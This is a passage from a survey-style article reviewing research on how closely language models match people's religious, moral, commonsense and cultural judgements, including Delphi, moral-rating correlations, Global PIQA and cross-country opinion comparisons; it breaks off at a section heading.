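The models' initial ratings were close to people's. When an expert used the word "mystery", people became less sure of their religious beliefs, but the models' ratings of religious beliefs hardly changed. For science, the models' ratings changed about as much as people's, or more. Asking three of the models again without any expert changed their ratings by 0.13 at most, so the larger changes came from the expert's words.

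In another of Guan's experiments, people found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, by 0.64 points on a similar scale. Four of the six models, playing participants from that study, clearly preferred the spiritual leader, and the other two had no clear preference. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics jargon, all six preferred the physicist. The models appear to have matched speakers to vocabulary, whereas people gave the scientist more credit even on spiritual matters. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

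Guan suggests two possible sources for the reaction to "mystery". Models could learn in pretraining that religious writing often treats mystery as fitting, while scientific writing treats it as a gap to fill. Post-training may also teach models to be respectful about faith. A general reluctance to doubt religion can't explain the reaction, because the same models gave religious beliefs low ratings when they answered as themselves. Comparing base and post-trained versions would help to decide between the two sources, but Guan tested only post-trained models.

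Argyle and colleagues hoped researchers could try out hypotheses on simulated samples before recruiting people. Anyone who piloted the "mystery" experiment on these six models would have seen starting beliefs that looked right, but would have wrongly predicted that the word "mystery" barely affects religious confidence.

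## Do models share people's moral common sense?

Moral common sense is the everyday moral judgements that most people make without any theory, such as that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes commonsense morality as the standards and principles that "most people intuitively accept". Researchers can compare a model's moral judgements with people's, as they do for other everyday claims, but a match is harder to interpret.

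Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, explain the difficulty using a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check by weighing the animal, but moral judgements can't be checked this way. If a model's answer matches a thousand people's judgement that a certain lie was acceptable, that judgement may be right, or the model may have learned a prejudice those people share.

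### Training a model on moral verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online in October 2021. Anyone could type in a situation and get a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it by taking an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense tests and training it further on 1.7 million examples of everyday situations and statements paired with verdicts (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

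Most of the examples came from Social Chemistry, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb that online workers wrote about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories. Jiang and colleagues turned these rules into about 1.45 million examples, partly by rewording them. For instance, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make a second example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no" as the right answer. The 1.7 million training examples therefore come from far fewer separate human judgements. Another source, the ETHICS test, deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

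The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 examples it had not seen and asked three online workers whether each verdict was plausible. By majority vote, the workers judged 92.8 percent plausible. In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4, and conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching.

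The comparison supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Delphi had trained on verdicts from the same collection as the test, and GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 percent when its prompt included some examples. On an automatic version of the test, Delphi reached 86.9 percent when trained on only 0.1 percent of its training examples (about 1,400). Much of its lead may have come from learning how these workers phrased their verdicts. "Plausible" is also a lenient standard for contested questions, where "it's okay" and "it's wrong" might both pass.

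Delphi adjusted some verdicts sensibly to the context, but others changed for no good reason:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | wrong |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30pm | rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | cruel |
| Torturing a cat if others don't see it | okay |
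| Performing genocide | wrong |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | okay |

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi said it was okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. It also reports that people easily got racist and sexist verdicts from the model, and that a disclaimer appeared on Delphi's website within days.

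Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and with 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original failures may therefore have reflected the fact that many poor people cannot exercise such rights in practice.

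The workers who produced Delphi's training data were mostly educated white Americans. Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Prediction or prescription?

Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of verdicts could help describe what a population thinks, provided researchers check it against surveys and experiments. But they object to a model that issues its own verdicts. A moral verdict is a claim about how people ought to act, so they argue that a system that produces verdicts is prescribing behaviour, whatever its developers intended. Because Delphi learned from the crowd's answers, its method in effect treats the average view as correct.

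The average view may be a prejudice. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is still the majority view in parts of Europe, and note that many people once thought slavery justified. Societies gave up such views through argument and dissent. When a model gives a verdict, there is nobody to argue with, and no particular person has to answer for it. They also point out that a wide variety of raters, which Jiang and colleagues count as a strength, helps only in describing people's views. A moral code would contradict itself if it included both sides of a disagreement, as a survey can.

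In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply to critics that Delphi is only meant to model facts about people, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", and not moral claims, such as "abandoning babies is bad". In the journal version, they also argue that learning from many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would.

Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls for their wider project. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later added that general principles of justice should be used to correct those patterns. Jiang and colleagues agree that a crowd's judgements need such correction, and write that their model, Delphi, is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide".

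The reply fairly describes the project's aim, but it doesn't fit what Delphi told its users. When a user describes a situation and Delphi answers "it's rude", that answer is a moral claim. An answer such as "most of our American raters would call this rude" would address much of the objection, because the user could accept it and still disagree with the raters.

Correcting the crowd's moral judgements is harder to reconcile with the aim of only describing them. The human-rights test counts every departure from the declaration as an error, whatever the raters believe. Jiang and colleagues also built a version of Delphi that applies ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It did 3.7 percent better on morally charged trick questions but 2 percent worse at matching the crowd's judgements. That seems a good trade, but making it requires a view about what is right as well as about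 what people think.

### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of check that Talat and colleagues ask for, comparing a model's moral ratings with people's ratings from psychological studies. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, they showed GPT-3.5 sixteen example scenarios, then had it rate 464 other short scenarios from five published papers on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, and it did better than Delphi despite having no special training for moral verdicts.

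The scenarios included yelling at a waiter, stealing a parking space and saving someone from being hit by a car. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which argues against using models in place of participants, notes that these scenarios vary widely in severity. This matters because extreme values heavily influence a correlation. The ratings below are invented and run from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral).

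| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a child from a burning car | +4 | +4 |
| Returning a lost wallet | +3 | +3 |
| Lying to spare a friend's feelings | +1 | −1 |
| Eating meat | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting a brother for shoplifting | −1 | +1 |
| Stealing from a charity | −3 | −3 |
| Torturing a dog | −4 | −4 |

Both columns average 0, so the correlation is the sum of the products of each pair, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

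correlation = 48 / √(52 × 52) = 0.92

The model puts the lie and the shoplifting brother in the wrong order, so the correlation for the three middle acts is −1, the lowest possible. This barely affects the overall correlation because the four extreme acts, which almost anyone could get right, contribute 50 of the 52 points in each sum of squares.

The invented case is deliberately extreme, and nothing suggests that GPT-3.5 generally judged contested acts the opposite way from people. But Dillion and colleagues report no separate correlation for contested scenarios, and the mismatches they describe involve such scenarios. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. In both cases, loyalty to one's own side conflicts with another value. Dillion and colleagues call the correlation "just one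 anecdote" and expect models to do worse where intuitions conflict.

A correlation also ignores differences in how strongly people and models judge. Matthew Grizzard led a study that compared predictions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlation was high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

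The human averages took 57 different values, but one model's ratings took just nine and the other's 16. The difference is partly because an average over many people can fall anywhere on the scale, whereas a single answer is usually a round number. Even so, the models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

On harder choices, models differ from people in a consistent direction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a research participant would. In the first study, they compared the models' answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall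 outcome against a moral rule.

In the first group of dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people. In the second, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People also tend to judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction (omission bias), but the models' preference for inaction was stronger.

In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found this preference again. They also report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have, so rewording a question could reverse the model's advice.

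The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" often means doing nothing. Suppose a model is asked whether someone should tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. It answers yes to "Should I tell her?" 20 percent of the time and no to "Should I keep quiet?" 40 percent of the time. Both answers favour telling her, so on average the model favours telling her 30 percent of the time, which is a preference for inaction. The 20-point gap between the two questions comes from the wording alone. A researcher who used only the first question would overestimate the preference for inaction.

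A tendency to say no might also help explain why two Claude 3 models rejected so many of the everyday claims in Nguyen and colleagues' study, though nobody has tested this.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand. That conclusion is probably too sweeping for ratings of single acts, which involve no choice between labelled options, but this sensitivity is a serious problem for studies that used only one format.

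### Recent tests on everyday cases

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found that models agreed with people about who had behaved well but attributed the behaviour to different motives. They used a story about a hospital doctor who bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated Dr Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. For each sample, Wu and Dreher collected 800 sets of ratings from each of five models, giving the model a new age, gender and student status each time.

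The table shows how much the average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | Good character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
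| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud, but they did not see a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected somewhat more hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the wish to help as stronger when Dr Bauer reported the fraud. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove this difference, because reporting did not change people's ratings of that wish.

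Correlations would have hidden much of the difference between the models' judgements and people's. Across the four versions of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated with people's at between 0.75 and 0.95. Llama's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of the smaller sample, even though it rated keeping quiet and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08). A high correlation across only four averages is weak evidence of agreement.

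The results also show that the preference for inaction has limits. All five models rated reporting fraud above staying silent on average, and three favoured it much more strongly than people did. This may be because the models were judging what somebody else had done rather than deciding what to do, or because reporting fraud breaks no obvious moral rule. However, the study used only one story, and several more capable models have come out since.

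*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on everyday situations in three versions: the original, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and negative ones lowered them. With a negative emotion, the small Llama 3.1 8B changed its rating by at least three points in more than 20 percent of cases, whereas GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely changed theirs more than slightly. Four people rated all three versions of 100 situations, and only one showed the models' usual pattern in full. Four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond, but their ratings don't suggest that the smaller model's large changes were human-like.

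The way researchers ask for a verdict still affects the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Superficial edits had little effect, but telling the story from another person's point of view often changed whom the models blamed, as did asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Verdicts changed most in cases that were already close calls.

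### Do models match the spread of moral opinion?

Models gave a narrow range of answers to moral questions, as they did to other opinion questions. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 but could not analyse six of them, because the model kept giving the same supposedly correct answer to questions on which people differ, including moral ones. In Wu and Dreher's study, 45 to 71 percent of responses, depending on the model, gave the top mark to all three statements about Dr Bauer's sense of duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings did not vary when Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator. The invented profiles also made little difference. The average ages of the two human samples were nearly 16 years apart, but an age gap of that size changed the models' ratings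 by at most 0.22 points.

Models' answers also vary less than people's in dilemmas that force a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models' preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash broadly match people's, but that the models follow these preferences almost every time, while people's answers are mixed.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gives a small example from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Among bilingual Persian-speaking students, 26.9 percent would push a man into its path, 34 percent would flip a switch to divert it, and 39.2 percent would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. This matched the students' responses poorly, because the students were divided and most often chose to do nothing. The models'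 choice is also an exception to the preference for inaction, perhaps because so much has been written about this problem.

A model's verdict is a good guide to the average person's for acts that nearly everybody praises or condemns. It is much less reliable when values conflict or when the question is why someone acted, and repeating the question won't reveal how many people disagree. Asking a model to estimate the share of people who would reach each verdict might work better, as it did for the economic opinions in the previous section. Most of these moral studies asked only for a verdict, so they don't show how well models can predict where people's moral opinions divide.

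## Whose everyday knowledge and opinions do models reflect?

A model can answer questions about a society's customs accurately without reflecting its opinions. When asked what colour brides wear in India, it may correctly answer red, but when asked whether divorce is justifiable, it may give an answer that most people there would reject. Researchers need an answer key from people who know the customs to check the first answer, and a survey of people's opinions to see whose views the second reflects.

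### Whose customs do models know?

Shen and colleagues (2024) used 125 questions for each of five countries. The right answers differ by country, as with which side of a car the driver sits on or what colour a traditional wedding dress usually is. With about four options per question, guessing would score roughly 25 percent. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4 got right.

| | United States | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
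|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 81 | 85 | 81 | 44 | 53 |
| Asked in Chinese, Hindi, Farsi or Swahili | – | 89 | 70 | 51 | 45 |

GPT-4 knew Chinese customs slightly better than American ones but did much worse on Iran and Kenya, so the division was not simply between the West and everywhere else. Asking in a local language improved its answers about China and Iran but worsened them for India and Kenya.

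The test can't show whether a wrong answer in Swahili about Kenya comes from a gap in the model's knowledge of the custom or from poor comprehension of Swahili. GPT-4 is now an old model, but this problem matters for newer models too.

*Global PIQA* (2025) helps separate these explanations. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries built this test, which covers 141 language varieties and has two parts. For the translated part, two English speakers wrote 109 questions about everyday objects and events, avoiding local customs as far as they could. Native speakers then corrected machine translations into 131 varieties, and the researchers dropped six questions that proved ambiguous, leaving 103. For the local part, contributors wrote 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, mostly without translation. About 60 percent of these questions involve local foods, traditions or other cultural details.

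A model that does badly on the translated part probably has trouble with the language. If it does well there but badly on the local part, it more likely lacks local knowledge. The test can't separate these two causes perfectly, because even plain questions about objects can depend on a language's vocabulary. One of the six dropped questions was about melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The researchers left out two more questions in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, because it has no words for north, south, east and west.

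Some leading closed models averaged above 90 percent on both parts. The best open model tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 82.4 percent on the translated part and 84.9 percent on the local part. On the translated part, it scored 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in Sub-Saharan African ones. Because the translated questions avoid local customs, most of that gap probably comes from weaker language skills rather than ignorance of African life.

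The scores on the two parts are not directly comparable. Translated questions have four options and local ones have two, so guessing scores 25 percent on one part and 50 percent on the other. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, then:

share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The table applies this formula to the best model's accuracy in five languages.

| Language | Accuracy, translated (%) | Accuracy, local (%) | Share known, translated (%) | Share known, local (%) |
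|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 | 11 | 30 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 | 16 | 50 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 | 55 | 78 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 | 89 | 44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 | 93 | 52 |

Even the best models barely understood Ekpeye and Idoma. They clearly understood Lingala and Plateau Malagasy but missed many of the local questions in those languages, and correcting for guessing more than doubles the gap between the two parts. *Global PIQA* attributes these drops to weak cultural knowledge. That is the most likely explanation, but different people wrote each language's local questions, and some sets are harder than others. With only 100 questions, a score of 72 percent also has a margin of error of about nine points.

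Choosing between two options is easier than recalling a custom unprompted, so a model that recognises a local dish in a list may still not mention it when the list is absent. Some contributors had language models draft the questions, and the Tamil group found the results "consistently inadequate". Two other groups reported keeping only 15 and 22 percent of the drafts. Part of the problem was that the models tended to write easy, generic questions.

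The contributors, most of them language-technology researchers, were asked to write questions that an average native speaker could answer, but they decided for themselves which questions met that standard. The test therefore measures what the contributors believe their communities know.

### Whose opinions do models give?

To find out whose opinions a model gives by default, researchers ask it survey questions without assigning it a role and compare its answers with those of different populations. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models this way with 1,489 questions from American polls. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), none of the nine matched the American population closely, and they represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers least well.

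Other early studies compared countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, report that Durmus and colleagues found gaps that persisted when the prompt named a country to represent. According to the trade site IT Brief, Atari and colleagues treated a model as one more country in the World Values Survey. They found that its answers most resembled those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

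Most of this evidence came from American models, so the lean might have reflected where companies built them. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* by giving two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One, already answered by about 500 people in each country, had 36 moral statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The other, already answered by more than 2,300 people in each country, had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

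The researchers rescaled each person's and each model's answers to have the same average and spread, then measured how similar they were. This makes their measure the same as a correlation, so it ignores how lenient a person or model is overall.

On both questionnaires, the models' answers were closer to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity was 0.30 higher with the Americans, and a model's country of origin changed this difference by only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, origin had no detectable effect. Like the American respondents, the models put more weight on caring for others than the Chinese respondents did. They also considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

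GPT-4, one of the twenty models, gave moral answers closer to those of Americans, although it had scored slightly higher on Chinese customs than on American ones in the test by Shen and colleagues.

Five models, including GPT-4o and ERNIE-4.5, refused some of the World Values Survey questions every time, so the main comparison on that survey covers only fifteen models. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Chinese participants differed more from one another than the Americans did, because any single set of answers would then match them less well. Some of the models' apparent American lean may have the same cause, but Haslett and colleagues found that the lean was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese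 average was closer to Chinese individuals, as expected, so those results are stronger evidence.

### Does the language of the question matter?

Asking in Chinese moved the models' answers only slightly towards those of Chinese respondents. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages. They used the languages of each country's survey to ask GPT-4o-mini whether various acts were justifiable. Its answers varied considerably between languages but were still closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries.

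Some of the model's departures from local opinion did not obviously reflect Western opinion. On tax evasion, bribery and travelling without a ticket, it gave nearly the lowest possible rating in every language and was stricter than people in most countries.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Whatever the language, the answers stayed closest to opinion in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers closer to opinion there than prompting in the country's language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

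The findings in Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* are compatible with these results, although they appear to conflict. Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers clustered more by language than by model. But a change of language can have a large effect on a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it. Suppose Chinese respondents rate an act 3 out of 10 on average, and a model rates it 6 in English and 8 in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese then moves the model's answer two points further from the Chinese average.

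### Advice on personal dilemmas

People ask an assistant for advice more often than they ask it to complete a survey. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents has a job offer abroad. The prompts were in English or a language of one of ten countries, and some also named the user's country.

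Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for local opinion, which came from one World Values Survey question per dilemma. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. Averaging the published scores gives these results for seven of the countries (figures are rounded):

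| User's country | Advice | Local opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than local opinion. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society. But the models gave Japanese users almost the same average advice as Mexican users, and that advice was on the individualist side of the scale. Japan stands out mainly because local opinion there scored so high on individualism.

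That score is doubtful. Japan has the maximum of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice could have been more individualist than local opinion. According to the paper, a score of 5.00 means the national average is at the very end of the survey question's scale. Practically every Japanese respondent would have had to give the same extreme answer, which is hard to believe. The scores may instead show where countries stand relative to one another, in which case subtracting them from the advice ratings makes little sense.

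The paper may also have used the wrong survey question. For both marriage dilemmas, it uses a question about divorce that it numbers 45, but Haslett and colleagues, who used the same wave of the survey, number the divorce question 185. Until someone rechecks the scores, the gaps for individual countries, including the reversal for Japan, are weak evidence.

The ratings of the advice don't depend on those scores. They show that the models adapted somewhat to the user, most of all for India, where the advice was almost exactly balanced between the individual and the family. Advice about work was an exception, as the models tended to advise caution about openly challenging a manager.

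These ratings are limited because the two rating models agreed only moderately (their scores correlated at 0.575), both knew the user's country, and nobody checked their ratings against human ratings. The dilemmas are also less balanced than intended. For example, a student who hates a degree and feels "suffocated every day" has more or less told the adviser that they want to leave. A sympathetic friend in Lagos might also suggest leaving, whatever most Nigerians think about obeying one's parents.

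### Differences within a country

National averages hide the fact that a model may match some people in a country much better than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, took its most common answer, and scored how close it was to each person's:

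similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged this over the questions that all ten models answered, then compared groups of people.

| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
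| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their income | People least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

The models' answers matched Sweden's best and Bulgaria's worst. On a five-point scale, the difference of 0.09 means that the models' answers were nearly half a point further from the average Bulgarian's than from the average Swede's on each question. The corresponding difference between women and men was only about a twentieth of a point.

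The models also better matched people with more education, higher incomes or more interest in politics. This extends the early findings about WEIRD societies to differences between individuals within Europe. But the models matched people living on farms and in the countryside better than those in other types of area, which doesn't fit the idea that models reflect the views of city professionals.

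The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of age, education, religion and other characteristics. Sweden's good score therefore doesn't seem to be simply a result of its having many educated, secular people. Living in Sweden or Bulgaria seems to matter in ways that these characteristics don't capture.

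A person's country is a poor guide to how well a model matches them. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation between individuals. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this to between 28 and 43 percent, which still left more than half unexplained for every model. For most models, country mattered less when the questions covered only basic personal values, such as how important tradition is to someone, than when they also covered opinions on public issues.

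### How precisely can a survey place a model?

Several studies place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which converts answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. The questions cover subjects such as trust, national pride, the importance of God, and whether abortion is justifiable. One coordinate runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal freedom.

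In 2026 *The Economist* used questions from the World Values Survey to place 25 leading models on a map with the same two axes. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that most models were in the secular, self-expressive corner, generally further into it than the countries there. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, was a partial exception because its answers were much less secular. The newspaper also asked the models questions from a poll of American voters, and the models' answers were much closer to Biden voters' than to Trump voters'.

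The nationality of a model's maker was a poor guide to the model's position. In *AI Worldviews*, a commentary on the article, the investor Tunguz points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, while two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, were far apart.

Such comparisons assume that a model has a fairly stable position. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this with twelve mostly small models and the ten questions Tao and colleagues had used. They repeated each question with the same prompt, then tried 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated:

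noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between prompts) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), meaning that a model's own answers varied more than the average answers of different models did. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11.

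The models still leaned Western. All ten that could be placed on the map were in the self-expressive half when the tone was neutral, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models.

These two results are compatible because the ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries. Suppose twelve models rate an act between 8 and 9 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one model's answers vary by 0.5. Its ratio is 1.25, so it fails the test. But if national averages for the same act range from 2 to 9, the model is clearly at the permissive end. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is closer to Dutch opinion than another, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the models as a group lean towards Western opinion.

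In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts, but any different number counted as a change. The standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training a model on a society's language is enough to bring it close to that society's values. One of their examples is AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, which refused to answer the question about national pride under every prompt and so had no position on the map. When they used the midpoint of the scale in place of the missing answer as a rough check, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They rightly treat this only as an illustration, since an answer supplied by the researchers is very little evidence of the model's values.

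In their results, all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was trained heavily on Chinese text, were in the self-expressive half. But on the secular axis, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.96 and the 7-billion-parameter model scored −0.60, a larger difference than any change of tone produced. Two models from one family can therefore appear to come from very different societies.

The researchers asked all ten questions in English, so they can't tell whether AceGPT would have answered questions in Arabic, or whether the Qwen models' answers would have been closer together in Chinese. This is a serious limitation because Han and Liu found that answers clustered by language.

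Refusals are also a problem because they are not random. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, which are among the ones that best distinguish countries. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of "how important is God", the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

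### What it means to resemble a population

A finding that a model resembles Americans usually means that Americans were the closest of the groups compared. Haslett and colleagues compared models only with Americans and Chinese people, so their study could not show whether another group was closer. McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab, which found that leading models often reflected Canadian public opinion more closely than American opinion. Both findings can be true, since a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and closer still to Canadians.

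A model's answers may also be far from those of the closest group. If most of *The Economist*'s models lie further towards the edge of the map than the countries in their corner, their nearest neighbour is just the country closest to that edge.

The result can even depend on whether researchers compare a model with a country's average or with its people. For example, suppose that on an invented question with answers from 1 to 5, half of the people in country A answer 1 and half answer 5, while everyone in country B answers 4. A model that answers 3 matches country A's average exactly, but its answer is closer to that of every person in country B than to that of anyone in country A.

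| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 3 | 4 |
| Model's distance from the average | 0 | 1 |
| Model's average distance from individuals | 2 | 1 |

The model's answer exactly matches the average in country A, although nobody there gives that answer. It is closer to the answers of individuals in country B than to those of individuals in country A. The cultural map and *LLMs and Cultural Values* compare models with national averages, while Wightman and colleagues and Haslett and colleagues compare them with individuals.

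Models often give such middle answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that they were fairly neutral on most topics and took progressive positions on a few, such as social tolerance, so a small number of questions may account for much of their closeness to the Netherlands. In the European study, the two models most similar to people overall, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the ones that tended to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point question, the middle answer is never more than two points from anyone's, so its similarity to every respondent's answer is at least 0.6, whereas an answer at the end of the scale can score as low as 0.2. Some of these two models' apparent agreement with Europeans may therefore come from choosing middle answers.

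## What determines which people's beliefs a model takes on?

Chinese and American models both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, so a developer's nationality explains little about whose beliefs its model takes on. Training explains more, because different people influence the model at each step, from those who write the pretraining text to those who write the rules for the finished assistant.

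### Who writes the text

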